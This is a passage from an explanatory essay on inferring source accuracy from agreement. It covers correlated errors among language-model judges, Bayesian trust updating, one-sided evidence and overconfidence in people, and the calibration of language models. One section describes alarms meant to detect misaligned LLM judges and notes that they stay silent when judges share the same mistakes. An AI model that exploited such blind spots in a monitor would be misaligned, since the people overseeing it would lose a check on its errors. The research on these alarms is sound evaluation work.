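If three almanacs are copies of one original, every pair agrees 100% of the time. Each product is 1, so the calculation gives all three an accuracy of 100%, even if the original is wrong. Comparing the copies repeats Roxanne's mistake of checking a gauge against itself.

Partial copying can be worse, because it also makes the independent source look less accurate than it is. Suppose two almanacs are copies of each other and are right 70% of the time, while an independent forecaster is right 80% of the time. The almanacs always agree with each other, and each agrees with the forecaster 62% of the time. The calculation then gives both almanacs an accuracy of 100% and the forecaster an accuracy of 62%, even though the forecaster is the most accurate of the three.

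A fourth source makes some copying detectable. If all four sources are independent, the product for A and B times the product for C and D must equal the product for A and C times the product for B and D. If two of the four are copies, this equality usually fails. Parisi and colleagues use a more general version of this idea to study what they call a cartel, a group of sources that all aim at the same false answers. They find that their method of combining answers can withstand a small cartel even when nobody knows which sources belong to it.

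No such test helps if every source belongs to the cartel. For example, four printers might each reproduce the same almanac and misprint 5% of its yes-or-no forecasts at random. Any two of them would agree about 90% of the time, the equality would hold, and the calculation would give each printer an accuracy of 95%, which is how accurately they copy the almanac. If the almanac is right half the time, the printers' forecasts are also right half the time.

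The reader therefore has to know already whether the sources are independent. She might know that two forecasters never met and use different instruments. If everything she knows about the forecasters comes from one almanac, she cannot find out whether they are independent.

### Language models often make the same mistakes

Developers often ask several language models the same question and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. These models come from different companies, but they learn from overlapping text in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent they are, using answers from more than 350 models.

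Their main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The 71 models there matched 60% of the time on average. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

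Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead people who answer independently. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

Shared errors distort the results when one model judges another's answers. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the mistake as correct. It also marks a right answer as wrong when it would have got the question wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore tended to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones.

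Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer to each of 1,000 questions was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then used the average correlation r between the judges' errors to estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as k correlated ones:

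k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges at that level of correlation would never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had been independent, the expected number of questions they all got wrong would have been less than one. On 29 of those 51, they all chose the same wrong answer. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges.

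These questions came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not share. Kohli sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them to account for shared difficulty. This explained only about 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or about 14% with finer sorting. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

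Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar loss in a larger panel and a greater loss among stronger models. The judges chose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five freely downloadable models with two prompts each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each 91–93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made mistakes together at 7.7 times the rate expected of independent judges, and provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

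Estimating judges' accuracy from their agreement gives too high a figure when they tend to make the same errors. If three judges were each 92% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, any two of them would agree about 94% of the time. From that agreement, the three-source calculation would estimate their accuracy at about 97%, which implies an error rate of about 3% when the true rate is 8%.

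Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, because the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of weaker, downloadable models. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Despite its greater independence, the mixed panel of eleven was less accurate on that set of questions than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%.

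Hossain and colleagues did not establish why the stronger models share more errors. When they trained three small models further as judges, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, so that kind of training alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. There is even less reason to assume that repeated samples from one model err independently, and the same caution applies when developers train a model on its own majority answer.

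### Alarms that disagreement can set off

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement because it proves that somebody is wrong, whether or not the sources are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this to build alarms for models that act as judges. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every type of answer. A program then checks each possible answer key to see whether all the judges could have met that standard, given how often each judge chose each answer. The alarm goes off if they could not have met it under any key.

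In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers, compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses. For each pair, a grader could prefer response A, prefer response B or call a tie.

| | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's grades | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4's grades | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |

With the key in the last row, the panel could be right on 5 of the 6 As, 10 of the 15 Bs and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 could be right on 4 of the 6 As, all 15 Bs and 3 of the 4 ties. Both could therefore reach at least two-thirds on every type of answer. No key lets both exceed two-thirds on every type. The panel could exceed it on B only if the key had at most 14 Bs, and GPT-4 could exceed it on A and on ties only if the key had at most 5 As and 4 ties. Such a key would cover at most 23 of the test's 25 questions.

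So the alarm should sound only if the user demands more than two-thirds. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any demand above 46% would set it off, but the key in the table shows otherwise. A demand of 50% would not set it off, even though GPT-4 matched a separate group of human experts on at most one of the seven pairs that those experts had called ties. The alarm depends on the best performance that the counts allow, and the judges' actual performance can be far worse.

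*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes other limits. A correctly calculated alarm never sounds when all the judges meet the standard, but it can't identify which judge is at fault, and it stays silent when the judges agree on the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did on 29 questions. Comparing the judges question by question, as well as by their totals, would catch more failures, because two judges who each chose A ten times and B ten times could still have disagreed on every question.

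An alarm can also mean that the questions have no single right answer. The human experts who graded the larger collection behind this example agreed with one another about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20% of questions that do have a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build an answer key from experts' votes should report what the experts' disagreements imply about their accuracy.

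### Judging a second source by the first

The methods above treat all sources alike at the start. A person with narrow experience usually doesn't, because she already believes what her first source told her. Suppose an almanac has left a reader 95% sure that the winter will be cold. She asks a neighbour, who she thinks is equally likely to be 90% accurate or guessing. He says it won't be cold.

If he is guessing, the chance that he would deny the claim is 50%. If he is 90% accurate, he would deny it either by mistake or because it is false:

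0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

His denial is therefore much more likely if he is guessing, and her trust that he is accurate should fall from 50% to 22%:

0.5 × 0.14 / (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.22

Her belief changes much less. His expected reliability before he spoke was 70%, so her confidence in a cold winter should be:

0.95 × 0.3 / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.89

If he had agreed with the almanac, her trust in him would have risen to 63%. Either way, she judges him by whether he matches the almanac, without checking the weather.

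This reasoning is sound if 95% of the claims she holds with 95% confidence are true. Most people who contradict such claims are wrong, and 89% of the claims that a neighbour like hers denied would be true. But if the almanac is right only half the time, an accurate neighbour would deny half of its claims, just as a guesser would. His denial would then be no evidence against him, and her overconfidence in the almanac would have led her to judge him unfairly.

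A long series of questions may not correct her. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the almanac is accurate and a 10% chance that its editors guess, while she is still evenly divided about the neighbour. Over thousands of questions, the neighbour and the almanac agree exactly half the time. At least one of them must be guessing, because two independent sources that both did better than chance would agree more often. Their rate of agreement doesn't show which, so she can only weigh the remaining possibilities by her initial probabilities.

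| Possibility | Starting probability | Probability after the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only the almanac is accurate | 45% | 82% |
| Only the neighbour is accurate | 5% | 9% |
| Both are guessing | 5% | 9% |
| Both are accurate | 45% | 0% |

Her trust in the neighbour falls from 50% to 9%, and her trust in the almanac falls only from 90% to 82%. Her trust would change in the same way if the neighbour were the accurate one. A third independent source could help her, because if it agreed with the neighbour much more than half the time, neither it nor the neighbour could be guessing.

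### Does updating trust in this way make beliefs more accurate?

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, call the reader's method expectation-based updating. They contrast it with outcome-based updating, in which a person compares a source's reports with what later happened, as researchers do when they evaluate a new pregnancy test. Expectation-based updating is intuitive, as when someone considers an acquaintance less reliable after hearing them claim that the Earth is flat. Experiments suggest that people do update this way, and some philosophers regard it as the rational way to treat testimony.

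Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models of the method. In one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfect or random, so a person can never conclude that it is usually wrong. The other, by Erik Olsson, allows every reliability x from 0 to 1. If p is the person's current confidence in what the source reports, she multiplies the weight she gives to each possible x by:

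x × p + (1 − x) × (1 − p)

She then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This gives more weight to high reliabilities if p is above 50% and to low ones if p is below 50%.

For example, suppose a source makes the same false claim three times to a listener who starts undecided about it. She weights each possible reliability in proportion to its size, so her expected reliability for the source is two-thirds.

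| After hearing | Confidence in the claim | Expected reliability of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 67% |
| One report | 67% | 67% |
| Two reports | 80% | 70% |
| Three reports | 90% | 75% |

The first report makes her believe the claim, and the later ones then seem to confirm that the source is reliable. Some of this is double counting, because Olsson's model treats each report as independent even when they share a source. A listener who fully accounted for the common source would still reach 80% confidence in the claim and an expected reliability of 73%. She started out thinking the source more likely to be right than wrong, and nothing in its reports counts against that.

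*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to measure the harm done by misjudging the quality of evidence and to compare ways of estimating that quality. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) summarises the results for agents who each received ten reports from one source. Some agents updated their trust using Olsson's method, and others kept it fixed at 66%. The two groups were about equally accurate in the end, though the updaters did slightly worse when the source was much better than chance. The updaters also could not recognise a source that was wrong more often than right, although Olsson's model allows for such sources.

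The updaters did better when they started with some independent knowledge. In one set of simulations, an agent's initial confidence in a claim matched how often such claims were true. The updaters then became somewhat more accurate than the fixed-trust agents, and their estimates of the source's reliability improved. But both groups made large errors under many conditions.

Fixed trust works better than one might expect because an agent can learn from many reports without knowing exactly how accurate they are. If the reports are independent and more likely to be right than wrong, the true ones will eventually outnumber the false ones by enough to convince her. If she assumes the reports are 66% accurate when they are really 90% accurate, she will still be convinced, but more slowly than she should be. An agent who updates her trust, however, can be misled by the first few reports and then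 discount the later ones that would have corrected her.

In 2024, Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30 to 90 agents who received evidence about the same claim. In some groups the agents' trust was fixed, and in others they updated it. A group counted as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. When agents did not communicate, fixed-trust groups never polarised, but some groups of updaters did. Communication increased polarisation in both kinds of group, but more among updaters, especially in larger networks.

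Two updaters can even move in opposite directions after hearing the same report. If one of them expects the source to be right only 40% of the time, she will treat its denial of a claim as evidence for the claim. The simulations probably exaggerate how extreme people would become, because the agents treat everything they hear as independent, even when their neighbours are passing on the same evidence. But the agents had no preferred conclusion, and became polarised only by using what they already believed to decide whom to trust.

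## Do people with narrow or one-sided experience misjudge their own accuracy?

Experiments show that one-sided experience can distort people's confidence even before they encounter a second source. People who have heard one side of a question tend to be at least as confident as people who have heard both, sometimes even when they know that half the arguments are missing.

### Hearing one side and knowing it

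Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students at San Jose State University neutral summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sues a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed during a visit to the staff. Some students, the "jurors", also read both sides' arguments and voted. The others read one side's arguments or none, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

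The researchers made it easy for the students to allow for the missing side. With each case, they reminded the students that the jurors had more information. Neither side's arguments added any facts to the summary, so a student could have worked out much of the missing argument herself.

Each student also gave a low and a high estimate, and was supposed to be 90% sure that the true number lay between them. A narrower range therefore meant more confidence. Jurors made the same predictions about their fellow jurors.

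| Arguments read | Average prediction (votes for the plaintiff out of 20) | Average width of the 90% range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Neither | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

The students' predictions leaned towards whichever side they had read. Their ranges were also slightly narrower than the jurors', by about 0.7 of a vote. They should have been wider, because the students had an extra reason to be unsure and their predictions were no more accurate.

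All the ranges were probably too narrow, though the jurors were less overconfident. If the errors roughly followed a bell curve, a range would have had to be about 15 votes wide for the jurors, and 18 for students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments, to contain the true number 90% of the time.

The bias was larger when 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video. Those who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, and those who saw only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7. Students who saw one lawyer again gave narrower ranges than those who saw both, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. In the written cases, the bias was greatest when the case was hardest to settle because both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments.

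In a final experiment with 149 students, Brenner and colleagues reduced the bias by asking half of them, before they made a prediction, whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The question cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker. They seem to have had a fair idea of what they were missing, but did not use it in their predictions unless they were asked about it first.

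Most of them also knew in principle how missing evidence should affect confidence, since 60% said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides. Brenner and colleagues suggest that writing out the missing arguments might help even more. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people do a similar exercise, listing reasons for and against each answer before choosing one.

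### Not knowing that there is another side

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied people who were not warned that any information was missing. They asked 1,261 US adults to advise a fictional school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one set of arguments.

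The one-sided readers rated the adequacy of their information as highly as the control group did, and felt just as competent to make a recommendation. They were more confident that their recommendation was the best one (71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for the control group). But their recommendations depended heavily on which article they had read. About 88% of those who had read the case for merging recommended a merger, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read the case against. Each group expected most other people to agree with it.

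Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people may seem obviously likely to follow an article if nobody tells them it is incomplete. It is reasonable to take such an article for a fair summary. They reply that people often face the same situation outside the laboratory, where nobody tells them what a source has left out.

The researchers could not measure accuracy directly because the school's dilemma had no agreed answer. But about 55% of the one-sided readers chose merging and about 45% chose staying separate, so at most about 55% could have been right. If their average confidence of 71 can be read as a probability, it was at least 16 points too high. By the same calculation, the control group was overconfident by at least 10 points.

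About half of the one-sided readers then read the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first opinions would stick, as they had in a 1979 experiment on attitudes to capital punishment. About two-thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough switched to bring support for merging close to the control group's 55%. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67. The researchers suspect people changed their minds more easily here because they had no earlier opinions about an imaginary school.

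Hearing the other side's arguments can make people more sure. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that a weak case for one side of a dispute often increased people's confidence in the opposing side. This can be sensible, because someone who expected a strong defence and heard a weak one has learned that the defence may have no better arguments.

### Confidence and consistency

The psychologist Asher Koriat's explanation of why one-sided evidence can be so convincing grew out of an experiment on guessing the meanings of foreign words. People matched pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They did better than chance and had some idea of when they were right, even though they could not check their answers against any knowledge of the languages. About 54% of the answers they called wild guesses were correct,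 compared with 66% of those they thought reasonably likely to be right.

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that a person facing a question with two possible answers calls a handful of considerations to mind, perhaps seven. These may be facts, associations or hunches. Each favours one answer, and she chooses the answer that most of them favour. Her confidence depends on how well they agree. If p is the share that favours her answer, Koriat measures their agreement by:

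1 − √(p × (1 − p))

This equals 1 if all seven considerations support her answer and about 0.5 if only four do, whether or not the considerations are true.

According to the model, people can usually tell their right answers from their wrong ones because, on most questions, most of what comes to mind supports the right answer. They should do badly when it supports a wrong one. Koriat tested this with 41 people and 105 general-knowledge questions, many chosen because they tend to mislead. Participants were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on questions that most people got right, but more confident in their wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. On the misleading questions, they were therefore worse than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

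Koriat also compared confidence with agreement, using 36 of the questions. Average confidence was about 12 points higher than the share of correct answers, but only about 7 points higher than the share of other participants who gave the same answer. When participants answered all 105 questions a second time, they repeated their first answer 95% of the time if their confidence in it had been above their own median, and 74% of the time if it had been below.

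Koriat uses "reliability" to mean this tendency to give the same answer again, not the share of answers that are true. Koriat (2024) still maintains that confidence tracks this tendency directly and accuracy only indirectly.

Koriat included so many misleading questions that the 12-point figure should not be taken as typical. Some researchers have reduced or eliminated overconfidence by choosing questions that represent a subject fairly, while others have found that it persists even then. His evidence is better for showing when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy than how overconfident people generally are.

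If Koriat is right, a narrow source makes people confident because its contents agree. Everything the almanac reader remembers about the coming winter comes from one well-edited book, so it will all favour the same forecast, whether the almanac is good or bad. Brenner and colleagues explain their own results similarly. The students who saw one side had read a coherent case, while the jurors had to weigh two conflicting cases.

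### Counting one source several times

A person may also have only one source without realising it, because several people have repeated what it says. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used five experiments, with 240 participants each, to test whether people allow for this. In the first, people read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article.

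Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with the optimistic view. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in the first two groups than in the third, along with the results of three later experiments with the same design.

| Topic | Four articles citing four sources | Four articles citing one source |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese economy | +15 | +13 |
| Swedish tax policy, in student essays | +12 | +11 |
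| Japanese economy, after naming the sources | +14 | +11 |
| Whether a bear had visited a school | +23 | +4 |

On economic questions, one expert cited four times was almost as convincing as four experts. Participants could usually pick out the sources they had seen, and the pattern remained among those who identified every source correctly, so forgetting does not explain it.

Trust in the journalists could explain some of the first result, because a reader might reasonably infer that an expert whom four reporters all chose to cite is a good one. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the reporters with students, who lacked the expertise to check a claim about tax policy, and got much the same result. They concede that readers might still have thought the students picked the most persuasive source.

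In another experiment, they first asked people whether agreement between articles is more believable when the articles have different sources or the same source. Half chose different sources, a third thought both equally believable, and the rest chose the same source. Even those who chose different sources did not clearly follow their own principle. Agreement among independent sources raised their ratings by 20 points and repetition of one source raised them by 14, but the 6-point difference was not statistically significant. With only about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

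The bear story shows that people can discount repetition. When four articles all relied on one student who claimed to have seen a bear, readers gave them little more weight than a single article. Retelling an economist's opinion adds just as little evidence as retelling a sighting, but this is less obvious. Most of what a person learns from a narrow set of sources is more like the economist's opinion.

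### What a little experience does to confidence

Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning tested whether people judge themselves better once they start finding out whether they are right, in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018). In four of their six studies, people learned to do tasks such as diagnosing fictitious "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect guides, and participants learned after every case whether they had been right, according to Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), an excerpt from an article Dunning co-wrote.

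The beginners started out cautious, rating their accuracy at 50% when about 55% of their first diagnoses were right, according to Duke in *BAD NEWS IN THE EVENT OF A ZOMBIE APOCALYPSE*. After a few cases, their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". Later cases challenged their ideas, and their confidence levelled off while their accuracy slowly improved, before confidence began to rise again.

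Sanchez and Dunning trace the bubble to theories that beginners form too eagerly from a few cases. Early feedback could encourage this. Suppose a beginner considers ten worthless rules for diagnosis, each with a 50% chance of being right about any patient. If the rules succeed or fail independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one will be right about all of the first three patients. She may then adopt it, believing the evidence has confirmed it. The chance that at least one will be right about all of the first ten patients is only about 1%.

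An introductory course can similarly make students worse at recognising what they do not know, even though they presumably learn some of the subject. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* describes research that tested whether students would claim to know financial terms the researchers had made up. After a semester of introductory finance, students claimed 56% more knowledge of these terms than before, while students taking a course on another subject claimed only 8% more.

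### Are the least skilled people the least aware of it?

The beginner's bubble differs from the better-known Dunning–Kruger effect, which compares people with different levels of skill. In 1999, Justin Kruger and Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves most. They argued that these people lacked the skills to answer well, which are also the skills needed to recognise a good answer.

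Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if everyone had equally little insight. Suppose people estimate how they rank against others, and their estimates follow this rule on average:

estimated percentile = 60 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

Suppose that people, regardless of skill, rate themselves slightly too highly and have only a rough idea of where they stand. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is about the 12th percentile, will place themselves near the 49th. The top quarter, whose average is near the 88th, will place themselves near the 71st. A graph of these figures looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though low skill doesn't make anyone in the example worse at judging themselves.

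Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, model people who are uncertain of their own ability and update their beliefs roughly as a Bayesian would. The model reproduces the Dunning–Kruger pattern. In the accompanying game, people learned to be overconfident faster than they learned their true ability.

A task's difficulty also affects how accurately people judge their own performance. Wikipedia's *Dunning–Kruger effect* describes a 2006 paper, *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, in which the best and worst performers predicted their results about equally well on moderately difficult tasks. When a task feels hard, people at every skill level may guess that they did badly, which would make the worst performers' guesses nearly right.

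The statistical argument shows that the famous graph is weak evidence for a double burden, but poor performers may still not know their limits. A better test compares people's confidence in their right answers with their confidence in their wrong ones. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026), a conference poster, reports such a comparison for 383 undergraduates who took a 20-question English test. Low performers were highly confident in both their correct and their incorrect answers, which supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

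The dispute applies less to the beginner's bubble. Sanchez and Dunning compared people's confidence with their accuracy at each stage as they gained experience, so the bubble does not come from sorting people by test score.

### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Beginners can become overconfident even with prompt feedback, but some people do better in the end. Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied the good decisions of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for doing better. The environment must be regular enough for the cues a person can observe to predict what will happen, and she must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what those cues mean.

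Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" when it gives people plentiful, accurate feedback on their judgements. He contrasts this with the case of a doctor who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor was spreading the disease with his hands, so his feedback was plentiful and prompt but worthless as evidence of his diagnostic skill.

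Predicting world politics usually meets neither condition, because events rarely repeat closely and a forecaster may wait years for a result. Macmillan Learning summarises the psychologist Philip Tetlock's collection of more than 27,000 expert predictions about world events. The experts were 80% confident on average but right less than 40% of the time. Those who were wrong often kept their confidence by saying they had almost been right. Experts learn little from feedback they can reinterpret in this way.

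Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is sound. They advised looking at the environment and her opportunities to learn from it. This fits Koriat's account well. After thousands of cases with clear outcomes, the considerations that come to an expert's mind are mostly ones that have led to correct answers, so when they support the same answer, that is a good sign that she is right. Without such outcomes, they can support a wrong answer just as strongly.

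A narrow expert can therefore be well calibrated within her field. Weather forecasters, who soon see whether it rained, are the usual example. Chess is also highly regular, and every game ends in a result. *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which chess players with more expertise estimated their own ability more accurately. Someone who has judged thousands of cases of one kind and learned every outcome may know her own accuracy better than a widely read person who has never checked his judgements against outcomes.

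Someone who is well calibrated in one kind of case may not be in others. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals often have skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and may not notice when they move from one to the other. A nurse might recognise a sick infant at a glance because she has seen many infants get better or worse within hours. She may find it just as easy to predict how a child will do at school, but she has had no comparable chance to learn whether such predictions are right.

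### Lacking other sources and distrusting them

Other people can also provide feedback, but only if a person is willing to listen to them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways of being cut off from such feedback. In an epistemic bubble, a person does not hear from some relevant sources, perhaps only because her friends share her views. In an echo chamber, she may hear from those sources often, but the people she trusts have taught her that outsiders are dishonest or ignorant.

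Gehlbach and colleagues' readers were in something like a bubble, because they had not seen the other arguments. One more article changed many of their minds. Someone in an echo chamber could read the same article and reject it because of where it came from. The almanac reader started out evenly divided about her neighbour and trusted him less when he contradicted the almanac, but a member of an echo chamber would expect him to be wrong from the start.

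Criticism from outside a group can even strengthen a member's trust in the people inside it. If a leader has warned his followers that newspapers will attack him, each attack seems to confirm what he said. The attacks are poor evidence that he is honest, since newspapers would also attack a leader who was lying. But a follower who already distrusts the newspapers may not consider that he could be lying.

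Nguyen thinks that members of echo chambers can be diligent and rational. Someone who grew up in one may check new claims carefully, but she checks them against the sources she learned to trust. He therefore doubts that more evidence will help her. He suggests that she needs to set aside the trust she has built up and start again, trusting all sources equally at first.

Nguyen's example is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading American white nationalist family and was being prepared for a role in the movement. At college, a Jewish fellow student began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners, and Black eventually left the movement. According to Nguyen, Black had to come to trust outsiders before their arguments could have much effect.

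## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Language models are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but their confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. In recent tests, they tend to be too confident on hard questions. Researchers measure a model's confidence in four main ways, which can give different numbers for the same answer.

### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

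The most direct method uses the probability the model gives its answer. In a multiple-choice test, this can be the probability of a single letter. For a longer answer, researchers can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but this penalises long answers. An answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 95% each has a total probability of only 36%. Researchers often correct for this by using a per-token average, which here would be 95%. Both figures can mislead because they measure how likely the wording is. A model that divides its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" may give almost no probability to any other city.

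One variant, P(True), avoids the problem of wording. Researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies. If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared several such methods on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the probability of the whole answer was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.48, while P(True) had an AUROC of 0.71.

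A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This can be done even with commercial models whose makers do not reveal token probabilities, but the model generates the number as it does any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its corpus how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.

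A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept each answer fixed and asked two models again for their confidence in it, using equivalent wordings. One version asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers then subtracted from 100%. Rewording the question changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. It moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, which would matter to anyone using that threshold to decide which answers to check.

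The third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and count how often it gives the same answer. Agreement among samples measures consistency, which is what Koriat means by "reliability" in people. Agreement is misleading when the model has learned something false and repeats it, because the repeated answers are not independent evidence. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each question from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake.

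The fourth method uses a probe, a small program that takes the numbers a model computes while processing text and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Researchers mark many of the model's answers right or wrong, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe can pick up information that is missing from the model's words, but it might also learn a shortcut, such as that the model often errs on questions about sport, which would help little with chemistry. Unlike the other three methods, a probe cannot be built without outcome feedback.

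### What training does to calibration

Research on this problem predates chatbots. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that neural networks were often poorly calibrated. They recommended temperature scaling, which makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, chosen to fit examples with known answers. A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues cast doubt on how far such corrections carry over. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues cite it as evidence that networks calibrated on one kind of data are seldom calibrated on another.

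In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. They also found that the probabilities models assigned to multiple-choice answers were fairly well calibrated. Later work found that this calibration tends to get worse when developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict its training text, into an assistant.

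*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured this change in six freely downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its metric, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

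The base models had calibration errors of 4 to 10 points. The versions trained as assistants were about 4 points more accurate on average, but their calibration errors were 8 to 38 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the errors further, to between 11 and 42 points.

The base models were well calibrated on only some measures. When the researchers showed them each option in turn and asked for a percentage, their calibration errors were 17 to 52 points. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had an error of about 4 points when measured by P(True) and 52 points when it stated a percentage.

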